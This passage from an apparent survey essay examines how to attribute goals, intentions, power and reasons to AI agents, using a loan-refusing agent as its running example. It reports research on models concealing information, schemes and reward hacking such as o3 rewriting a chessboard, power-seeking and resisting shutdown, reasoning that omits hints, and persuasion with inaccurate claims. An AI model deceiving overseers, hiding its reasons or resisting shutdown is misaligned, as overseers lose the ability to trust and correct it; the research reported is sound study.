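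Step 4 is harder to interpret. A conscientious loan officer might keep recording her honest verdict on each file after a lottery had made it irrelevant, and we would not conclude that she had never been trying to avoid losses. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Their proof that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals assumes, among other things, that every agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value and settles ties by a fixed order of preference. Both language models and loan officers may fit this description only loosely.

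### What the refusal was for

The refusal saved the bank an expected loss and left Dana without a van. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to tell which of these outcomes the system intended. An agent intended to cause an outcome through its action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

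The same numbers as before give these results for Dana:

- **Avoiding the loss.** If the bank were sure to avoid any loss even when it granted the loan, granting would be worth 0.7 × 200 = 140. That is better than the 0 from refusing, so the system refused in order to avoid a loss.
- **Leaving Dana without a van.** If she were sure to go without the van even with the loan, perhaps because the seller had withdrawn it, and her chance of default stayed the same, granting would still be worth −160. So the system did not intend to deprive her of the van.

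This seems right, and we would say the same about a human officer. The definition describes what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent wanted. Indirect intent is broader and also covers side effects that were almost certain, which might include Dana's loss of the van.

The simple definition needs refining when an agent has several reasons for an action. If each loan also cost 150 to administer, granting it would be worth −310. Removing the risk of loss would raise this only to −10, and removing the administrative cost would raise it only to −160. Neither change alone would make granting as good as refusing, but both together would raise its value to +140. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing the whole set would make an alternative at least as good as the agent's choice, and guaranteeing any smaller part of the set would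 not. By this definition, the system intended to avoid both the loss and the administrative cost.

A further refinement restricts intention to circumstances where the action makes a difference. If Dana would have repaid, the system did not intentionally prevent a loss by refusing her, because there was no loss to prevent. The definition also counts necessary means as intended. If a robot has to resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to resist.

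All this requires knowing what the system expects and values, which nobody can read directly off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, on which a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that would behave optimally under every such guarantee and that changes its policy only when doing so is strictly better.

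Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still went to the right-hand end, so it had not been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

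Ward and colleagues then test GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In a game where it was told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

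In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach the user to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because telling the model that an outcome is guaranteed can also change what it believes or pursues.

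The same problem affects the more convincing cases. Ward and colleagues present single exchanges, which might have gone differently on another run. It would be better to run each version many times and to include a control in which the user adds an irrelevant sentence. The apple serves as this control in the banana game, but the heart-attack case has none.

### Scores for goal-directedness

Two other proposals measure how agent-like a system is by how well a goal predicts its behaviour, which is Dennett's idea in mathematical form. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. An "agent" explanation is that the system pursues some goal with occasional mistakes, and a "device" explanation is that it follows some rule from inputs to outputs. If both are equally likely at the start, then

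P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + B)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and B is its probability averaged over the possible rules. Suppose that the agent explanations give each of the bank's decisions a probability of 0.9 on average and the device explanations give 0.6. After one decision, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 per cent. After ten such decisions it is about 98 per cent.

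Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it could have done so in 36, because a system not aiming at the balloon would have been unlikely to get there at all.

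On this approach, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is clearly an agent, even if it only reacts to the current position, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count such a network as an agent, because its policy stops changing once training ends. They also object that Orseau's method uses only what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

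MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. For a single decision between n options, the score of a policy π for a goal U is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

with p(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′, s))

Here u(d, s) is the expected value of option d in situation s, and E is the average over the situations that arise and what the system does in them. The second line is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/T. This formula predicts random choices when β is zero and nearly perfect pursuit of the goal when β is large. The score is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than guessing does, using the level of competence, β, that fits best. A mouse that chooses between left and right at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese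 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Suppose half the applicants bring a guarantor, which makes lending to them worth 110, while lending to the others is worth −160. A system that grants exactly the profitable loans scores 0.69 for the goal of profit, and one that refuses everybody scores about 0.02. But if no applicant brings a guarantor, refusing everybody is the best policy, and the system that always refuses also scores 0.69. A fixed rule can therefore look perfectly goal-directed until circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

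A high score is strong evidence that the system's performance on the goal is no accident. A system that always made the worst possible loans would score as high as one that always made the best, so a high score does not mean that the system performs well. Scores add up over decisions, so ten two-way decisions can yield a score of up to 6.9. A low score may only mean that someone tested for the wrong goal. In experiments on a small grid, policies that were optimal for reaching a target area scored lower for that goal when the area was larger, because a large area is easier to reach without aiming for it.

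What is measured matters especially for language models. Any system that makes no random draws gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces. The bank would therefore learn nothing by scoring Dana's agent on the text of its letters. It would have to score the agent on something the letters affect, such as profit.

### Power as options

The argument that AI systems will seek power also has a mathematical version. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a given position as its average ability to achieve goals from there. Leaving aside an adjustment for time,

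POWER(s) = average over goals of V(s)

where V(s) is the most that the best possible behaviour could achieve from position s for a given goal.

Suppose a goal gives every final outcome a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose the better of two, it gets 2/3, and if it can choose the best of three, it gets 3/4. More options raise the average because one of them is more likely to suit the goal. Turner and colleagues showed that, in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps options open and avoids being shut down. They also give examples in which the more powerful position is a detour, so the result is not true by definition.

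The original theorems were about perfect decision-makers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many imperfect ones, including any whose choices depend only on the expected value of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as their learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on, though they may have learned something else.

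POWER measures "power to", not "power over". If Dana's agent can either approve or refuse her, it has a POWER of 2/3, and if it can also refer her to a manager, it has 3/4. The numbers would be the same if the agent were choosing between the same number of lamp colours in an empty room. Dana's interests do not affect the calculation, because the definition treats her as part of the environment.

One could use the same idea to measure the agent's power over the loan applicant, by calculating how much her POWER depends on what the agent does. If she can reach three outcomes with the loan and two without it, the agent's decision changes her POWER by 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. This would measure the agent's effect on her options, but not on her beliefs or desires, and it would not show whether the bank effectively controlled the decision.

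A causal diagram that includes people comes closer to capturing power over others. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that might push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, it reflects how people changed after seeing recommendations. The system's policy then depends on how people react to being influenced, and Kenton and colleagues say that the system can be interpreted as influencing them in a goal-directed way. This is evidence that the system's effect on users' opinions is not accidental, though the company may still be able to stop it.

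### Where the system ends

For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was too cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them.

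Applied to the bank, this gives a different answer for each boundary:

| What we count as the system | What happens when the guarantor steps in | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet | It keeps refusing | No |
| The spreadsheet and the credit department | The department rewrites the rule | Yes |
| The language model's weights | They stay the same, and news of the guarantor is one more input | Probably not |
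| The model with its instructions and tools | It may start granting loans once it has the news | Yes, if it switches for the right reason |

The last two rows describe the same machine and differ only in whether we treat the bank's instructions as part of the policy or as something the policy responds to. If people have to retrain the model before it switches, the adaptation is at least partly theirs.

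Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this. Besides the boundary, an observer must choose which causes to include, what counts as having a goal and what counts as adapting. For example, any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally, so the observer needs some further principle to rule out trivial goals. Similarly, a policy with a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the mapping itself has to change. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof.

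Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument requires. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but someone who wants to know whether it is safe to jump off has to use the ground. Some boundaries also suit Dana's questions better than others. She has to leave the engineers outside the boundary if she wants to know whether the software would reconsider her case before anyone rewrote it, but include them if she wants to know whether the bank as a whole responds to changed circumstances. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

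The choice of variables can even change the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which a critic estimates how good each action would be and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed diagram of the system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser diagram, which they also consider accurate, contains only one.

Their method has particular trouble with agents that share a goal. In their example, a robot helps a person and has exactly the same goal, and the procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It could make the same mistake if Dana's agent and the bank's managers all pursue the bank's profit. So even a clear pass would show only that the refusal served a goal, not that the goal was the software's own.

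## Experiments on models' goals and stated reasons

Even if Dana's agent passed the guarantor experiment, the bank wouldn't know whose goal the refusal served, or whether the stated reason, "income too irregular", was why the agent refused. Researchers have started to collect evidence on both points. They study a model's goals mostly by making it choose between options. They check its stated reasons by changing its situation and seeing whether its explanations change to match.

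### Consistent preferences

If a model has goals of its own, its choices should be consistent with one another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested this on more than 20 language models, including GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had the models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". Because an answer can vary by chance or depend on which option comes first, they repeated the questions and presented the pairs in both orders.

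They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has utility 1 and a horse 0, each with variance 0.5, the model should pick the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

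The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Choosing at random in each comparison would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

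Some of the preferences were ugly. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted this, so the value does not seem to come from the developer's intentions.

But a system can rank options consistently without valuing them. The bank's spreadsheet, which ranks applicants by how much their income varies, never produces a cycle, and nobody thinks it values steady incomes. The language models' consistency is stronger evidence of values, because nobody had given them a rule for comparing kayaks with parrots, and because the researchers could partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. Still, every choice was hypothetical, including GPT-4o's choices about trading lives.

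Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal anything stable. They gave five models, again including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and varied only the order of the answer options or the reply format (a number or words). The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking a model to give its reasons before its rating changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So if the bank told its agent to write its reasons first, the agent might make different decisions as well as explain them better.

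Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4o repeat the comparison of lives from different countries. On a four-point scale with no middle, GPT-4o ranked the countries unequally, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed when they translated or rephrased the questions, placed them within long stretches of computer code, or relabelled the options. But the model could not decline to choose in any of these checks. The researchers also noticed that models sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and argued that this was how a model expressed indifference when it had to answer.

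The result undermines the exchange rate, since someone who thought one Japanese life worth ten American ones would hardly say she was indifferent every time she had the chance. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o values all lives equally and that the forced choice created the ranking. Developers train models to give even-handed answers, and "No preference" may be one of them. A person can also sincerely deny a prejudice that shows up in her choices. Khan and colleagues add that preferences may still be stable in narrower settings.

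### Choosing a task and then doing it

A better experiment would make the model act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between tasks, then required them to do, or at least start, the one they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For the same length of output, the models were usually more likely to pick the shorter version when the job was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap was larger in more capable models.

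In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled effect was −310 Elo points, which means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one at the baseline level only about one time in seven. An agent with this preference might do its job badly in a way the bank would not expect, for example by putting off the files of applicants it would have to disappoint.

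Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. For instance, the models did not like tedious work, although developers often reward models for doing it. The models also preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had created by working backwards from what models write when they can write anything. The models therefore liked being asked for what they would have written anyway, which might be a preference or might only show that a text predictor favors familiar text. Writing quality may also have affected the comparison, because the models preferred well-written questions, and a language model had helped write the leisure questions, while the others came from Quora.

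Because the model has to do the task, its choice has a consequence. But this gives the model an incentive only if it minds doing 160 conversions instead of 80, and whether models mind anything is part of the dispute.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore tested whether models would work harder for what they prefer. They first ranked outcomes for seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or near the bottom of the model's ranking. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome each would fund.

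The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so there was no detectable effect. The models were able to write better. When the researchers added an appeal to try hard, the pieces won 76.8 per cent of the time. When the money would go to a plainly harmful cause, the pieces won only 40.5 per cent of the time against pieces written with no cause attached.

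Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice experiment are no evidence that they motivate the model elsewhere. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the preferences are unreal. A conscientious loan officer who prefers cats to dogs would not write worse letters because her employer donates to a dog shelter. The result for harmful causes also shows that what happens afterwards can affect a model's work, at least when developers have probably trained it to avoid that outcome.

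A model's preferences may predict its later actions better when the later task resembles the earlier choice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe a model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which includes experiments on investment choices, broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences, but warns that those preferences may not suit the person who delegates a task. For example, if the model under Dana's agent is more cautious than the bank, it will turn down freelancers whom the bank would have accepted.

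### Four ways to misread a model

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses a simple example to show how easily an observer can read a goal into behaviour. A machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit having done so. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, although nothing in it is trying to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov tests one model from each of two families, Gemma and Qwen. Their weights are public, so he could read the score of each possible answer before the software sampled one.

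A model's report of an earlier decision doesn't prove that it made one. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten options and to reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained exactly the same text, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. The models could report a secret choice consistently if they were given one. When he wrote a particular choice into the instructions beforehand, they gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability.

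A model can also output an answer it did not favour. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked about its contents. The models sometimes gave a false answer even though the true one had the higher score. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false. In many other cases the settings ruled false answers out, so how truthful a model looks depends partly on settings that are not part of the model.

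The next mistake is to assume that a model favours a false answer in order to mislead, when it may have misunderstood the question. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trader who has acted on a confidential tip and has to answer a manager's question about it. He varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she did not, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, even though nothing was at stake financially. So the models' answers depended partly on whether the manager could still be fooled. But the effect varied greatly with the wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 points and 1 point when it was phrased negatively.

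The models did not behave like traders who wanted profit, though. Shkolnikov gave the trader the objective of making as much money as possible, and varied whether hiding the tip would save the gains or lose them. A trader who wanted the money should hide the tip in the first case and admit it in the second. But when the questions were phrased positively, the objective made both models favour hiding it more in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. The instruction seems to have led the models to play a character who keeps quiet more than to pursue a goal. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because his checks suggested that the models had not properly registered who gained and who lost.

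A strategy that is new in a conversation did not necessarily originate with the model. Shkolnikov compared models that had only a motive for concealment with models that also had instructions to conceal. The instructions raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the motive alone did not have the same effect. The experiment does not show whether the models could work out such a strategy in other circumstances. If they did, they might have drawn on the many examples of human deceit in their training data.

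### Whether origin decides ownership

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. This is more demanding than the thin sense of agency, which requires only that a system pursue goals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's output depends on its training, on the text it receives and perhaps on a random draw.
2. A draw can change which output appears, but it supplies no goal.
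3. Training and the text can already explain any goal that the behaviour seems to serve.
4. So the behaviour gives us no reason to suppose that the model has a further goal of its own.

He applies this even to the AI agents that broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, because their instructions gave them the goal and ordinary software kept them running.

The obvious objection is that the argument seems to apply to people too. The loan officer wants to keep her job because she wants to feed her children and be well thought of. Evolution and her parents account for the first desire and much of the second, and the bank told her what would count as doing the job well. If a goal with an outside source can never be one's own, she has no goals of her own. Having chosen her goals wouldn't help, because she would have chosen them in light of other goals that also came from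 somewhere.

Shkolnikov doesn't discuss this objection, but he says that bacteria and Venus flytraps can have agency because persistent internal states and biological objectives organise what they do. The flytrap's objective came from natural selection, and the flytrap didn't choose it any more than a model chooses its training. So if the flytrap has agency, a model can't be disqualified just because its goal came from outside. Whether it has agency must depend on something about how the goal works now.

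Shkolnikov may be making a more modest argument, that behaviour we can explain by a goal in the instructions is no evidence of any other goal. This argument applies to people without absurdity. If an officer refuses carpenters because the bank's manual says so, her refusals don't show what she thinks of carpenters. To find out, we would look at what she does without the manual.

One can do much the same with a model. Training resembles upbringing in that its effects persist from one conversation to the next, while a prompt is more like an order from an employer. If a goal disappears when someone deletes a line from the prompt, it is reasonable to attribute the goal to whoever wrote that line. Dana's agent probably wants to avoid losses only because its prompt tells it to. If so, it is what *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls an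 agentic tool, which can act with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. Aversion to tedious work is a better candidate for a model's own goal, because Wang and colleagues did not tell any model to dislike Roman numerals.

Models from different companies share many of these preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models absorbed them from similar training data. That would not by itself make the preferences any less the models' own. Nearly all people like sweet food because they inherited the taste from their ancestors, but each person's liking for it is still their own.

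A more serious objection is that developers can rewrite a model's preferences at will. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's choices rose from 73 to 91 per cent. If a neurosurgeon changed the loan officer's goals overnight, we might well say that the new goals were the surgeon's. Parents also shape their children on purpose, but they do it slowly, and the child can argue back and later reject what she was taught. This suggests a goal is more fully an agent's own when the agent could examine it and give it up, which is close to what Dung requires for acting on reasons. Nobody has shown that a model's preferences meet this standard. The standard is also a matter of degree, and many people have never examined some of their own goals, such as wanting to be well thought of.

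### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Whether an apparent goal is the model's own becomes an urgent question when nobody wanted the model to have that goal. Researchers call the covert, strategic pursuit of such goals "scheming", and several groups have reported that models sometimes do this in tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this research repeats the mistakes of 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach language to apes.

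A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers were impressed, but they had not worked out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

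Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in loaded language. In one case, a researcher suggested a website for hiring workers to GPT-4 and had to use it on the model's behalf, but the story is often repeated as GPT-4 deciding to hire a worker online and lying to him. A study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include moves that were merely unexpected, which might just have been bad moves.

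Summerfield and colleagues' best example is a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other. Yet some of the alarming results have the same structure, in which a model is given two conflicting instructions and sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. They differ only in having a more sinister cover story. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, whose convincing performances as gangsters don't show that they want to hurt people.

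Even if an AI agent is only playing a part, as an actor does, its actions can have real effects. An agent with access to a bank's systems, for example, can send real letters. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know how often it would do harm, but doesn't need to settle whether it means to. Showing that harmful behaviour can occur, which is all that some of the original researchers claimed to do, is already useful for that decision. Summerfield and colleagues say that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their criticism also doesn't undermine every result. They accept, for instance, that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the chessboard in 74 per cent of its games.

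Some later work has the controls they asked for. Shkolnikov changed only what the manager knew, and so could show that the models were not just following instructions or giving false answers at random. That is better evidence of strategy than a striking transcript, but he still declines to infer that the strategy was the model's own.

### Reasons that the model leaves out

Whoever the goal belongs to, Dana would still like to know whether the agent based its decision on her income. If it wrote out its reasoning before deciding, she might ask to read it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far people can trust such reasoning.

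Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A or an answer hidden in the data that came with the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

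This could happen to Dana. Suppose a branch employee had typed "probably a no" at the top of her file. The agent might refuse her because of the note but write a page explaining the refusal by her monthly deposits instead.

Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often we should expect a model to omit a hint in these experiments, because researchers disagree about how the model's working relates to its underlying computation. This is a fair objection to calling the omissions deceitful, but a weaker one to the narrower conclusion that the working was incomplete, since the comparison with answers the model gave without the hint shows that something relevant was missing.

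Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The results may also depend on the kind of hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported later in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, the models' working nearly always showed that they had used it. If so, the working is most trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it. The agent could be swayed by "probably a no" without writing anything, but it might have to write out a calculation to see how much Dana's income varies.

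An explanation written after the decision is less reliable. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the software sometimes drew one of the ten options at random and added it to the conversation. When asked why they had chosen it, the models gave reasons, even though they had not made the choice. When he supplied both a choice and a reason for it in advance, they reported that reason. So a model can report a reason it has been given, but it will also produce one when there was none.

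### Looking inside

If a model's writing is an unreliable guide to its reasons, one might look for them in the network instead. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported an internal workspace in language models whose contents affect what the models do. In Dana's case, if a representation of her irregular income were active in the agent before it decided, and suppressing it turned the refusal into an approval, that would be much better evidence than the letter of why the agent refused her. But it would only be evidence about causes, and Graff would still ask whether the agent took the income to count against her.

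Researchers can also look inside a model to check whether it can report on itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the pattern at the right place and strength. The concept did not appear in the conversation, so the model could not have identified it by reading the text.

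In another experiment, which bears more directly on reasons, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and would make up an explanation for it. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state and not just on the transcript. This qualifies Shkolnikov's warning about later reports. They cannot *by themselves* establish an earlier state, but they may sometimes depend on one. The model's explanation was still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

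A success rate of 20 per cent under favourable conditions is not much to rely on. Knowing why it refused a loan would also take more than noticing an injected concept, because the model would have to tell which of many active concepts caused the refusal.

### What people know about their own reasons

People are not very good at reporting their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited things like the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

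Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases report a plausible reason for choosing stockings, which they work out much as a bystander would, without observing the cause of their choice. These reports are often right, because the plausible reason is often the real one. A language model is well equipped to do the same, since it has learned from a huge amount of writing about why people do things. Its explanation of a refusal could be a good guess about why lenders refuse people like Dana.

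Just as the stocking experiment doesn't show that shoppers never act for reasons, the 25 per cent figure from the experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't show that models never do. But we have grounds for trusting people's explanations that we mostly lack for models. A friend who says she left the party because she was tired was probably aware of being tired, and we know from our own experience roughly when such reports go wrong. With models, we have to find this out by experiment. Shoppers' poor record at explaining their choices is also no reason to accept a poor record from a loan agent, which may write thousands of explanations a night.

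To measure how often its agent's letters are right, the bank could take 200 refusals that cite irregular income, replace the uneven deposits with steady ones with the same total, and rerun each file several times. If 180 of the files were now usually approved, irregular income would have made a difference in most of the refusals. If only 60 were, most applicants would have received a plausible but wrong explanation. The agent is easier to test this way than a human officer, who would remember Dana's file when she saw it again.

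## Experiments and surveys on people who deal with AI

Having power over people means being able to affect them, so experiments on models alone cannot measure it. Researchers have also run experiments on people who use or encounter AI systems. Those that measure how an AI system affects people's opinions also provide evidence about the system. Studies of how people behave after handing a task to a machine, or what they think of a machine that has done harm, may reveal much more about people than about machines.

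### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a language model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which showed how much ratings change without an attempt at persuasion.

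In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions about 14 points further than the control chats did. World-championship debaters moved opinions about 6 points less than the models, even though they had researched the issues, practised on real participants and could win bonuses of £1,000. After the debaters had practised against the AI with a coaching tool, the gap was still about 4 points. In the third experiment, professional canvassers, who had typically held some 10,000 such conversations, moved opinions 5.9 points less than the models.

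The models seem to have won by saying more. They sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to send 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

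The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a chat with Claude Opus 4.6, a chat with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, or a control chat. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

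These results support Lazar's first condition for power, that a system can substantially affect someone. The models changed what people believed and what they did with their money. However, a two-point effect after several months is small, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and were talking to strangers, so the models might have less influence when competing with a friend's advice.

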